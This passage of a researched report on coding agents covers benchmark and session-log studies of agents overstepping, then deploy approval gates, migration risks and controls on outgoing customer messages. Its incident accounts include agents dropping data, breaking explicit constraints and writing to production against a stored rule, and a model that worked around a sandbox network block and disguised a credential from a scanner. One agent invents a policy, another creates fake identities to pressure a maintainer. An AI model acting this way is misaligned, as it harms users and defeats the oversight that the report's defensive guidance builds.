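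*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates, based on 716 tasks in stateful workspaces, where an agent's changes persist, so a table it drops in its second step is still missing in its tenth. Each run starts with a fresh project containing code, settings and sometimes a database. Runs are scored mainly on the commands the agent ran and what they changed.

The tasks fall into three scenarios:

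- **Embedded injection (289 tasks).** Somebody has planted a malicious instruction in a source file, build script, log or tool output.
- **Risky self-selection (186 tasks).** There is no attacker, but a quick, destructive way of doing the job sits beside a safe one.
- **Contextual warnings (241 tasks).** The request sounds fine, but a readme, code comment or settings file shows that carrying it out here would be unsafe.

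Hu and colleagues also sort the tasks into eight categories by the harm at stake: code tampering, data destruction, file-system destruction, information leaks, outbound network connections, privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions), unauthorized access, and persistence (changes that keep working in later sessions, such as a scheduled job).

In one self-selection task, the user asks the agent to deal with stale build files for a project called web-preview. One tool moves only that project's files into quarantine. Another is faster and needs only one argument, but it empties a cache that other projects share. The agent has to read the notes and pick the narrower tool, but it doesn't have to refuse anything.

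All 13 models caused harm in more than half of the runs counted, from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages leave out runs in which the model failed without doing harm or refused when a safe route existed. Models caused harm in 68.3% of self-selection runs and 70.1% of runs with planted instructions, so an attacker made surprisingly little difference. Harm was most common in the warning tasks, at 82.5%. Hu and colleagues attributed 47.7% of the harmful runs to the model misunderstanding its task, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on honest mistakes.

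Their checks sometimes flagged harmless commands, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shall We Approve?* when they reran the 682 tasks that need only a shell. One task's check, for example, couldn't distinguish Git's cautious branch deletion (`-d`) from the forced one (`-D`). With corrected scoring and no approval step, GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 19.7% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 52.7%. GLM-5.3-Flash also completed more tasks safely (57.4%, against 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2), so its lower harm rate didn't come from doing nothing. These harm rates were the baseline for testing automated approvers, the best of which cut GLM-5.3-Flash's harm rate to 6.7%.

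Hu and colleagues had reported 79.6% for the same DeepSeek model. Part of the gap arises because they excluded the 13.8% of runs they labelled incapable. Counting those runs lowers their figure to about 69%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the corrected scoring, the smaller set of tasks and differences in how the two teams ran the model. SABER percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the runs were scored.

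### What real sessions add

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used developers' objections to determine what users wanted, whereas in a staged task the researcher decides. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories and had GPT-5.4 find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded nearly half of these episodes as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

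In 10.20% of the episodes, the agent went beyond the stated scope on its own initiative. It might treat a question about the code as permission to change it, or turn a small fix into a redesign. In 38.33%, the agent broke an explicit constraint, which is closer to what happened during Replit's code freeze. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they can't be compared with the benchmark rates. Across all sessions, there were about 8 cases of overreach and 30 broken constraints per 100 sessions, and some sessions contained several.

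The logs also show the actual consequences of these failures, which can only be estimated from a staged task. In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent finalizing a release without confirmation, or rewriting Git history and deleting uncommitted work. Most of the 11 harmed the wider project or something outside it.

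The developers, who were reading along, deserve more credit for that low number than the agents do. Where the log recorded a problem being fixed, the developer had to object first in 91.49% of cases, and the agent caught its own error in 2.99%. Agents that work unattended for hours don't have that protection, and the damage they do may also reach further. Among the episodes that caused damage, 7.82% of those in command-line tools affected external systems, compared with 1.60% of those in code editors.

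Logs can miss incidents that benchmarks would catch. If an agent deleted a coworker's branch and nobody mentioned it in the chat, Tang and colleagues would not count it, but an automatic comparison of the server before and after would detect it. Their sessions also come from developers who chose to publish their logs, so they include very little private company work, which is presumably where most production access is.

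### Do newer models overstep less?

Some newer models probably cause harm less often than their predecessors, but the improvement is uneven. In SABER, GLM-5 caused harm less often than the older GLM-4.7 (71.0% against 77.0%), while DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm more often than the older V3 (79.6% against 72.4%). Hu and colleagues suggest this is partly because V3.2 is more competent, and a model that gets further into a task has more chances to break something.

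The best sign of progress comes from comparing two studies. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GLM-5 caused harm in about 63% of all its runs. Using SABER's original scoring, Wu and colleagues later found harm in 22.9% of tasks for its successor, GLM-5.3-Flash. Differences between the set-ups may explain part of the drop, since DeepSeek-V3.2 also did better in the later study. But it improved by much less, so some of the GLM improvement looks real.

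More capable models aren't necessarily more restrained. When Qu and colleagues tested models inside Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped more than twice as often as GLM-4.6 or MiniMax-M2.7. Anthropic says it documented overeager behaviour in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on that model's testing. The company's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and another that attempted migrations on a production database.

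In real sessions between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less and less often per message. Overreach made up a shrinking share of their complaints, so complaints about it must also have become rarer per message. Broken constraints made up a growing share. Tang and colleagues couldn't separate the results by model, and part of the overall decline may reflect a shift towards command-line tools, where developers send more messages per session and object in a smaller share of them.

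None of these studies covers Claude Opus 5, the model in the July 2026 Supabase case. The sessions Tang and colleagues studied end before its release, and the teams led by Ji, Qu, Hu and Wu didn't test it.

### From a benchmark rate to a working day

A benchmark rate of 20% doesn't mean that an agent will overstep on one in five of tomorrow's tasks. The studies divide by very different totals:

| Study | What counts | Out of | Result |
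|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Wrong target or excessive scope | All runs, mostly on vague requests | 27.0–46.3% |
| Qu and colleagues | At least one overeager action | Runs on harmless tasks with traps | 0.2–27.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | Any safety violation | Runs on hazardous tasks, leaving out incapable ones | 54.7–84.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | Harm specific to the task | Judged shell-only tasks from SABER | 19.7% and 52.7% |
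| Tang and colleagues | Overreach a developer objected to | All recorded complaints | 10.20% |

The expected number of oversteps in a day is roughly the number of tasks, times the share of tasks that contain a hazard, times the chance that the agent mishandles a hazard when it meets one. The staged tests estimate only the last factor, and none of these studies measured the share of ordinary tasks that contain a hazard. If a developer gives an agent 30 tasks a day and the agent mishandles 20% of hazards, she can expect an overstep about every 17 working days if one task in a hundred contains a hazard, or three a week if one in ten does.

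The estimate also doesn't measure severity, which depends on what the agent can reach. Ji and colleagues say their rates don't predict incidents where people approve actions, because their agents ran without confirmation and without the context a real operator would have.

Tang and colleagues' 11 hard-to-reverse cases amount to about one in every 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a company with 100 developers who each run five sessions a day could expect one about every four working days. The rate is very rough, because GPT-5.4's severity labels matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

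## Why is a deploy command treated differently from a code edit?

The harm from an overstep depends on what the agent was changing. While the agent edits a file in the hotel group's booking code, no guest's request runs through that file, and Git keeps every version the developer has committed. After a deploy, the edited code handles guests' bookings and starts writing its own records. The deploy often also changes things that other programs rely on, such as server settings, network rules and the database.

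Those records are easy to overlook. Suppose a deploy on Friday morning introduces a bug that charges every guest for only one night, however long the stay. The team notices in the afternoon and restores the old code within two minutes, but the nineteen bookings made in between still have the wrong price, and each of those guests has a confirmation showing it.

Version control can't repair those bookings because it stores the code and the migration scripts, not the rows that the scripts change. Teams often write a reverse script for each migration, but reversing a migration that dropped a column only creates an empty column with the same name.

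Claude Code's auto mode makes much the same distinction. At launch, it blocked by default production deploys, mass deletions in cloud storage, and force pushes, which overwrite shared code history, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*.

### Renaming a column

The booking database stores each guest's arrival date in a column called `arrival`. The developer asks her agent to rename it `check_in_date`, to match two other tables. One database command does this in well under a second without losing any data, and another command reverses it.

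Renaming the `arrival` column to `check_in_date` causes failures during a deploy because the deploy replaces the website's four servers one after another. For a few minutes, old code that reads `arrival` and new code that reads `check_in_date` use the same database, so some servers fail whichever name the column has. Some migration tools can also delete the column's data. They compare the old and new descriptions of the table, find one column missing and another added, and generate a command that drops the first and creates the second.

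Careful teams avoid both problems by keeping two columns for a while, a method called expand and contract:

| Step | Change | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty column, `check_in_date` | Drop it, since it holds nothing |
| 2 | Deploy code that writes to both columns and reads `arrival` | Redeploy the previous version |
| 3 | Copy the old values into `check_in_date` | Nothing to undo, since the site still reads `arrival` |
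| 4 | Deploy code that reads `check_in_date` and still writes to both | Redeploy the previous version, since `arrival` is up to date |
| 5 | Deploy code that no longer uses `arrival` | Copy recent values back into `arrival`, then redeploy |
| 6 | Drop `arrival` | **No easy return:** somebody has to recover the old values from a backup |

Suppose the agent gave the new column the type `date`, which suits its name, but the old column, `arrival`, held both a date and a time. The website shows only dates, so nothing looks wrong. All the tests pass, and the agent drops `arrival` two days after step 5. Three weeks later, the manager runs the monthly report on late arrivals that she uses to plan night staffing, and it fails.

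The arrival times now exist only in backups. Restoring the whole database would erase three weeks of bookings, so the team has to load an old backup next to the live database and copy the times across. Bookings made after step 5 have no stored arrival time.

The developer's one small task included several deploys that an agent could reasonably run alone and one that it shouldn't. Her approval on the first day doesn't cover step 6 well, because nobody knew then whether the copy would lose anything or who else was reading the column. The drop should have its own pull request and approval.

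### The usual gate, step by step

Microsoft's *Design human-in-the-loop workflows*, a training unit for teams that use agents, recommends putting people at decision points such as merging, deploying and access to secrets. A typical pipeline does so in roughly this order:

1. The code host refuses direct pushes to the main branch, so the agent has to work on a branch of its own and open a pull request.
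2. Someone other than the author reviews the change. For sensitive folders, such as migrations, a list of code owners determines who that must be.
3. Automated checks build the code, run the tests and scan for known weaknesses. The host blocks the merge until they pass.
4. After the merge, the pipeline pauses before the production environment until one of its named approvers lets it continue.
5. The pipeline then receives the deploy credential and runs the deploy. The agent never holds that credential.

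The other four steps depend on the fifth, because an agent with a login that can change production directly can bypass them all, as the agent at PocketOS did with a token it had found. The pipeline's script needs protection too, because anyone who can edit it can make it skip the tests or print the credential. Teams can require code owners to approve changes to the script.

Microsoft also sensibly advises against letting two production deploys overlap, but its sample setting cancels the running deploy when a newer one starts. Making the newer deploy wait is safer, because the running one may be halfway through a migration.

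Some agents call a deployment service directly, so the check has to happen at that call. Anthropic publishes a sample script for this that uses an insurer's customer portal as its example. Claude Code runs the script before every release. The script allows releases to the development environment, requires the person running the session to confirm releases to staging, and blocks production releases unless the company's change system holds an approved ticket for exactly that version of the code, so that an approval for one version can't be used to release a later one.

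Anthropic acknowledges that its sample script identifies each environment by a label somebody chose, so a server labelled as development could lead to production. An engineer can also change the script's result by altering the session it runs in. Anthropic therefore recommends that the production server check the ticket as well, and warns that the gate works only if the agent cannot write to the ticket records. Any check that runs on a developer's own machine needs a similar second check elsewhere.

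### Why it takes a second person

The rule that authors can't approve their own changes comes from separation of duties, a control that stops any one person from carrying out a whole process alone. It guards against both fraud and honest mistakes. In banking it is often called maker/checker. Mojaloop's *Change management*, the guidance for an open-source payments platform, applies that term to software, where one person makes a change and another validates it.

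Financial regulators still expect separation of duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, encourages firms to have different people approve and implement material changes, such as cloud migrations and new payment systems.

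Coding agents can make it possible to satisfy a rule requiring a second person's approval without a second person reviewing the change. If the agent opens a pull request under the developer's name, the code host can stop her from approving it. If the agent has its own account, she may be able to approve a change that she requested and no one else has seen. To prevent this, the rule has to treat the agent and whoever directs it as one party.

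The University of Cambridge uses two bots to meet a similar requirement. One opens merge requests that update the outside software the university's projects depend on. The system won't merge these without an approver other than the author, so a second bot approves those that the first has marked for automatic merging. This may well be safe for routine updates because the tests still have to pass, but the second approver adds very little.

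In Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, 44.3% of 230 agent-written pull requests that larger GitHub projects merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. The share that nobody read is probably lower, because the person who merged a change may have read it without leaving a review.

### The case against approval

Critics argue that requiring approval makes deploys more dangerous. Changes pile up while they wait for approval and then go out together. When a release containing forty changes breaks something, the team has to work out which change caused it, and some were written weeks earlier. A team that deploys one small change at a time knows immediately which change is at fault and can undo it while the author still remembers how it works. The approver often knows the system less well than the author does and has little basis for refusing. Other people may also be less careful because they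 assume the approver has checked. Agents strengthen each of these objections because they can produce changes faster than anybody can read them.

The best-known evidence for this view predates coding agents and comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group at Google Cloud. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people about how their organisations build and release software. It sorted them into four performance groups using deployment frequency, the time from finished code to production, the time to recover from a failure, and the share of changes that failed.

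Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, had to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data also supported the critics' argument that more approvals lead to slower, larger releases, which fail more often.

This evidence is weaker than its many citations suggest. The 2.6 figure is a poor measure of safety, because the lowest group is partly defined by slow and infrequent deploys, which an approval board causes almost automatically. Everyone answered only once, so the survey can't show whether the boards or the release problems came first. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after problems with releases, so bad releases may explain the boards. The researchers also recruited through mailing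 lists and social media and asked people to pass the survey on, which favours teams already interested in these methods. The lack of a link between approval and failure rates is more relevant, but a survey of this kind could easily miss a modest benefit.

A review of real production changes by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority is consistent with this. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) reports that the review covered about a million changes at financial firms. Advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they saw, and some firms rejected none in all of 2019. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, the regulator also linked frequent releases and automated infrastructure to successful changes. A board that never rejects anything is hard to defend as a filter, but it may still be useful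 if teams prepare more carefully when they know they will face it.

The outage in High Scalability's title fits the argument less well. The regulator found that none of the Swedish bank's controls had caught "the deviation", which suggests that somebody got around the documented process. If so, the case is a better argument for building the gate into the pipeline, where people can't skip it, than for removing it.

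Most of this evidence concerns outside boards. DORA still recommended that a teammate review each change before the merge, alongside automated tests, and considered that review enough for separation of duties. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that teams should flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny, and describes treating all changes alike as a mistake. The pipeline described above, with its peer reviewer and automated checks, is already close to that advice. Its production approver fits too, if that person works on the system and only risky changes need their approval.

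The 2024 DORA report estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. The 2025 edition measured outcomes differently, so the two years aren't directly comparable. TechTarget quoted Nathen Harvey, who leads the research, as seeing a modest improvement in the results, but higher AI adoption still went with less stable delivery. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) wrote that AI amplifies whatever a team already does well or badly, and warned that more changes lead to instability where tests are weak and feedback is slow.

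Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) disputes the idea that good engineering practice protects a team. It reports that quality fell as volume rose at every stage after the code was written, but Faros is a vendor reporting on its own data. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), an essay on DORA's more recent work, says performance dips soon after teams adopt AI, partly because their approval systems were designed for a lower volume of code. The essay argues that the strain won't ease until teams redesign those systems.

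### Teams that have removed the reviewer

Some companies have already done so for part of their work. The most useful evidence comes from the hosting company Vercel, because it includes a comparison group. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how a language model labels every pull request in the company's largest code repository as high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high risk and need a human reviewer, as do changes to more than about a hundred files. An agent approves the rest, mostly styling, documentation, tests and features that are still switched off.

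Vercel later reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. There were too few reverts to show which group was safer, and engineers could still ask for a review, so the trickier changes may have ended up in the reviewed group. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%. With roughly 230 unreviewed merges a week, that rate would mean more than one revert a week, which is tolerable when the mistake is a wrong colour.

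The risk labels are a bigger worry because Vercel's model misses some dangerous changes. It marks 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, though fixed rules also protect certain folders. In the one rollback that involved an incident, the model had correctly marked the change as high risk, and a person approved it anyway. That counts against the reviewer, but it doesn't show that the agent would have stopped the change.

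At the customer-service software company Intercom, code reaches production an average of 12 minutes after a merge, so approving a merge amounts to approving a deploy. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves over 19% of pull requests in the company's two main codebases without review by a second engineer. The reviewing agent does not approve large changes, and the engineer who ships a change has to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back.

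Intercom also reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of those written by people. This is weak evidence that agents write more reliable code, because they are involved in over 93% of the company's pull requests, and the few that people still write themselves are probably unusual and may well be harder.

Other companies have published similar results. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reported 500 AI-approved changes at Customer.io with no production incidents. These companies are describing their own successes, and a team whose trial went badly has less reason to write about it. A few hundred changes also reveal little about rare disasters. If one unreviewed change in 5,000 wiped a table, most trials of this size would include no such change.

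PagerDuty, which sells software for managing outages, has been more cautious. PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes how its engineers sort changes into ten kinds of work, with schema migrations near the risky end, and five levels of impact, based on how far a change reaches and how easily someone could undo it. They track how often people approve the agent's work unchanged in each of the fifty combinations. As of July 2026, they had not switched on automatic merging. They point out that an unchanged approval could mean either excellent work or a reviewer who barely looked, and that they stop getting this evidence once changes merge automatically. They plan to have people review a sample of automatically merged changes.

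The legal position depends on which rules apply. Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a consistent, documented change process but not specifically manual peer review, and Intercom consulted its auditors before expanding its system. Both were dealing mainly with general security standards. The same argument may not work for a bank whose regulator wants different people to approve and implement changes.

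### Limiting the damage from a bad deploy

If nobody reviews a deploy, the team depends more on catching and undoing the bad ones.

In a staged release, the new version first serves a small share of visitors, perhaps 5%. The team, or a program, compares its error rate with the old version's before sending it more traffic. This limits how many visitors faulty code affects, but it doesn't contain a faulty migration, because both versions usually share one database. The comparison also needs enough traffic to reveal a problem. If the hotel group takes 40 bookings a day, a 5% stage handles two of them. A bug that breaks one booking in a hundred would take about 50 days on average to appear there.

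Rollback restores the previous version of the code, and some pipelines do this automatically when errors pass a set limit. It works well for crashes. The Friday pricing bug produced no errors, so an automatic rollback would never have started, and a manual one didn't correct the bookings. A migration can also make rollback harmful. After step 6 of the rename, the version from step 4 would try to write to a column that no longer exists, so restoring it could turn a minor fault into an outage.

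Delayed deletion hides the data first and destroys it later, as Railway now does for volumes that customers delete through its API. It protects against commands that nobody recognised as dangerous, if somebody notices the loss in time. A delay of 48 hours wouldn't have saved the hotel's arrival times, because the report that used them ran once a month. If the team had renamed the old column to `arrival_unused` and kept it for five weeks, the report would have failed while the values were still there. Delayed deletion doesn't help when a command overwrites data with wrong values, since nothing is deleted.

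Backups allow recovery from errors that get past the other three safeguards. They need to be in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't reach, because otherwise one command can delete both the data and its copies, as Grigorev's did. If an error goes unnoticed for months, all the surviving backups may contain it. Teams also often don't know whether they can recover. In DORA's 2019 survey, only 40% of respondents ran any of the listed kinds of disaster-recovery test at least once a year.

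### Which deploys could run without approval

The trials support automatic approval for small changes to documentation, styling, tests and ordinary application code, as long as the change doesn't touch stored data, sign-in, payments, permissions or infrastructure. They support it for teams that have good tests, can roll back in minutes and have someone on duty, including on weekends, who would notice a problem.

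Automatic rollback also makes sense when the database structure hasn't changed, because waiting for an approver prolongs the outage. Deploys to staging rarely need a person's approval if staging has no route to production and holds no real customer data.

The risk of dependency updates is harder to judge. PagerDuty puts them near the low-risk end and Cambridge already merges some of them automatically, but they bring in outside code, and a malicious new version could pass every test. Waiting several days before merging gives others time to discover a malicious version, although urgent security fixes need to be merged sooner.

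Migrations that only add something, such as step 1 of the rename, look safe enough in principle, though on a large table even adding a column can block other queries for a while, depending on the database. The published trials don't cover these migrations, since Vercel sends data changes to a person and PagerDuty ranks schema migrations as risky. A team could reasonably start automating additive migrations after rehearsing each one on a full-size copy.

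This evidence does not support letting an agent drop columns or tables, delete infrastructure, or change the pipeline or its permissions on its own. A feature that shipped switched off needs another review when someone switches it on, because its low-risk label applied only while nobody could use it.

In all of these cases, the deploy credential can stay with the pipeline. Automatic approval means that the pipeline deploys without waiting for a person, so the agent still doesn't need production access. The pipeline can also stop many dangerous changes by running a plain text search on each migration and requiring a person's approval if it contains a command such as `DROP`, `TRUNCATE` or `DELETE`. That search would have stopped step 6 of the rename, but not the copy in step 3 that left out the arrival times.

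## Why are messages to customers held for a person to send?

Rollbacks and backups can't undo an email that has already reached a customer. The email may make a promise or reveal another customer's details, and a faulty script can send it to every address the company holds. Companies therefore often let an agent write messages but have a person send them. There is little public evidence of coding agents writing to customers by mistake, so the case for this limit depends mostly on the risks above and on other kinds of incidents.

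### How a coding agent gets hold of a channel

The hotel group's website sends each guest a confirmation through an email service, using the company's API key. The developer has a test script that sends a sample confirmation so she can check the layout. The script uses the real key because the email wouldn't arrive without it. When she asks her agent to reword the confirmation, the agent may well run the script to check its work. If the project is connected to the live database and the script sends to the address on the newest booking, the test email goes to a real guest.

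Agents also set up these services. *Claude Code Insights*, a usage report on one developer's work, describes Claude Code connecting a family-networking app to Twilio, which sends texts, Resend, which sends email, and Firebase, which many apps use for push notifications. An agent can't fully test such a connection without a working key, and a push key typically allows sending to every phone that has the app installed. Some vendors package access to these services for agents. Anthropic's *A Twilio PM on building a self-learning development platform with Claude Code* promotes a plugin with 425 Twilio tools.

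Agents can also reach customers through a support inbox. In a usage report on Clawsights, a developer had Claude Code sort open customer conversations in Intercom, draft answers and send approved replies. The standard connection turned out to be read-only, and when that got in the way, a custom command-line tool that could do more was added to the project. This is one self-reported example.

An agent that helps during outages may have a key to the status page, where the company announces outages, and a new post there often triggers an email to every subscriber. An agent that can open pull requests can usually use the same login to comment on public projects.

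A database write can also send messages. In *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes telling Claude that a show was live on stage and his app wasn't working. Claude used the deployment tool to get the production database's address and set the show's status to "live" directly, although a rule in its stored memory required a migration. On a site that alerts followers when a show starts, the same one-line change would have notified all of them.

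### Why a sent message is hard to undo

Sending an email puts a copy on a server that belongs to somebody else. The "undo send" button in some email programs only delays sending by a few seconds. Once the email is sent, the company can send a correction, but some people will read only the first message, and others will already have acted on it. A company can edit its status page, but subscribers still have the original text in their email.

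A correction helps even less when the message disclosed private information. Suppose a hotel's agent fills in a letter to guests from two lists, and one list is off by a row. Each guest then receives the next guest's name, dates and door code. The hotel can change the door codes, but it can't make guests forget who else is staying there, and in the EU it may have to report the breach to a regulator within 72 hours.

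These problems get worse when an agent can message many customers quickly. If the hotel group has 6,000 past guests and its email service accepts ten messages a second, one loop can reach all of them in ten minutes. Even a harmless-looking script might send a message, time out waiting for the email service to respond, treat the message as failed, and send it again.

### The thin record on coding agents, and two chatbot cases

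No well-documented public case shows a coding agent sending test or unapproved messages to real customers. The closest is a complaint in Claude Code's public issue tracker, which Agarwal retells in *Claude Code's memory is theater*. Over five days and several sessions, the agent reportedly broke its own restrictions, and a loop called a live service 36 times in 15 minutes, each time sending a customer a welcome email. Agarwal's account is second-hand and muddled. He mentions several customers in the headline but only one in the text, and he doesn't make clear whether the agent or the developer set up the loop.

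The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that this rarely happens. A stray test email seldom makes the news, and the recipient can't tell whether an agent or a developer sent it.

Two chatbot cases illustrate the consequences, though neither involved a coding agent. The first is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled that out. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but Air Canada wouldn't pay the difference from the bereavement fare.

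Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

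Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to be accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. He didn't treat the chatbot's words as a contract, so the ruling doesn't mean that a company must honour whatever its chatbot promises. Air Canada also invoked its contract terms without producing them, so a company that produced its terms might do better, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. But his reasoning didn't depend on the technology, and a company would probably struggle to argue that the agent was responsible for a refund promise emailed from the company's own address.

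In the other case, a company lost customers. In April 2025, users of the Cursor code editor were logged out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who wrote to support got an email from "Sam", a bot, which said this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The bot had invented the policy. The story spread through developer forums within days, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions.

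Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, apologised on Reddit and wrote that the company had no such policy. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* attributes the logouts to a bug in how the software managed sessions. The false explanation therefore also did harm because customers who believed it had no reason to keep reporting the bug. Cursor has since labelled AI-written support emails, according to eWeek.

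### Two agents that posted in public

There is better evidence about agents posting on public code sites, where software companies deal with customers and outside contributors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal test of a model built to work alone for long periods. The task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions called for a pull request on GitHub. The test environment blocked outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a way around the block and then opened the pull request.

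OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by an Anthropic model that another company was testing. Nobody seems to have been harmed, since the leaked material was a useful training method. If a customer list had leaked instead, closing the page would have done just as little to contain it.

The second incident was more hostile. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 when an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), the agent created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into the project, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages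 and files directly to real people.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers don't indicate how often an ordinary coding agent would take such actions. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and AISI couldn't establish when, or whether, it understood that it was dealing with real people. The account also comes from AISI itself, which plans an outside review but declined interview requests from Scientific American.

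AISI had given this agent internet access so that it could download tools, but the agent also made its own accounts and used them to write to people. A coding agent with open internet access can therefore send messages even if it has no email key.

### Controls on sending

An instruction to ask before sending is a weak control. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox and wait for her approval. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. On her real inbox it deleted emails without asking, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. "Ask before you send" is the same kind of rule. Stronger controls run in the email service, or on a server in front of it, where the agent can't change them.

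The agent saves a message as a draft, and a person sends it from an account the agent can't use. Some email services grant drafting and sending as a single permission, in which case the agent should write its drafts to a separate queue. The system should send exactly the version the person saw, with the same recipients and attachments, so the agent can't change it afterwards. For a bulk message, the person needs to see the number of recipients and several finished copies, because a template that begins "Dear [name]" looks fine even when the names are wrong.

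Having a person review and send messages takes little time when there are few of them. The hotel group's eleven double bookings need eleven apologies, and the manager already has to decide who keeps each room. The agent can write the apologies in a minute, and she can read and send them in a quarter of an hour.

A mail catcher is a program that accepts email as a real server would, displays it, and never forwards it. If the developer's laptop and the staging site use only the catcher, the agent can test confirmation emails repeatedly without reaching anyone. The laptop then doesn't need the key for the real email service. A staging database copied from production also needs every customer's address replaced with one at `example.com`, a domain reserved for examples.

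A server in front of the email service can enforce a recipient allow-list by forwarding messages only to approved addresses, such as those of the development team. It also has to check CC and BCC recipients, and a group address on the list can pass mail on to outsiders. In production, where guests have to receive email, a narrower rule can replace the fixed list by allowing a reply only to the guest who wrote in.

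A volume cap should count recipients, because a single request can often carry many addresses. With a limit of 50 an hour, a runaway loop that the team notices after half an hour will have written to at most 50 guests instead of all 6,000. That limit wouldn't have stopped the 36 welcome emails in Agarwal's account, but a rule of one welcome email per customer would have stopped them after the first. Holding bulk messages for ten minutes before sending also helps, for the same reason that Railway now delays deletions.

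Giving the agent its own key and sender address lets the team see which messages it sent and revoke the key without stopping booking confirmations. Using a separate subdomain also reduces the risk that spam complaints about the agent's messages will hurt delivery of the confirmations. Neither measure prevents the agent from sending a bad message.

A text filter that looks for passwords or personal details is a useful extra, but a persistent agent may get past it. OpenAI described its long-running model disguising a credential so that an automated scanner wouldn't detect it.

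Each of these controls misses some mistakes that another would catch:

| Mistake | What would stop it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A test script emails a real guest | A mail catcher or an allow-list of staff | A volume cap |
| A loop welcomes one customer 36 times | A cap for each recipient | A generous cap on the total |
| Each guest gets the next guest's details | A person who checks finished copies against the bookings | A separate sending identity |
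| A reply invents a policy | A person who knows the real policy | Every control on recipients or volume |
| The agent posts from an account it made | Limits on which sites it can reach | Every control on the company's own key |

### Support bots already write to customers

A coding agent's messages to customers are held for a person to send because an agent with an email key can write to anyone, about anything, without having seen the refund policy. The message may also be a side effect of a task that had nothing to do with customers. Many companies let support bots answer customers with nobody checking each reply, but a support bot typically answers someone who has just written in, within that conversation, on a limited range of subjects. The company has presumably given it the relevant policies and tested it on customers' questions.

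These limits reduce how far a mistake spreads, but they don't make the answers true. Air Canada's chatbot and Cursor's Sam gave customers false answers even though answering questions was their only job. A bot that gets a fact wrong can also repeat the error to every customer who asks, so the damage can grow, though more slowly than in a bulk mailing.

Who receives the messages also matters. Nolan (2025) reported in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* that, by December 2025, an AI help desk handled 80% of support tickets from Cursor's own employees. Internal support is a sensible place to start using AI because an employee who gets a wrong answer can ask a colleague and is unlikely to cancel a subscription.

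The same reasoning suggests that a coding agent could send some messages without a person. If a guest reports a broken button and the agent's fix goes live, the agent could trigger a single prewritten message telling that guest the button works again. It would choose neither the wording nor the recipient, so it would have less freedom than most support bots.

### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

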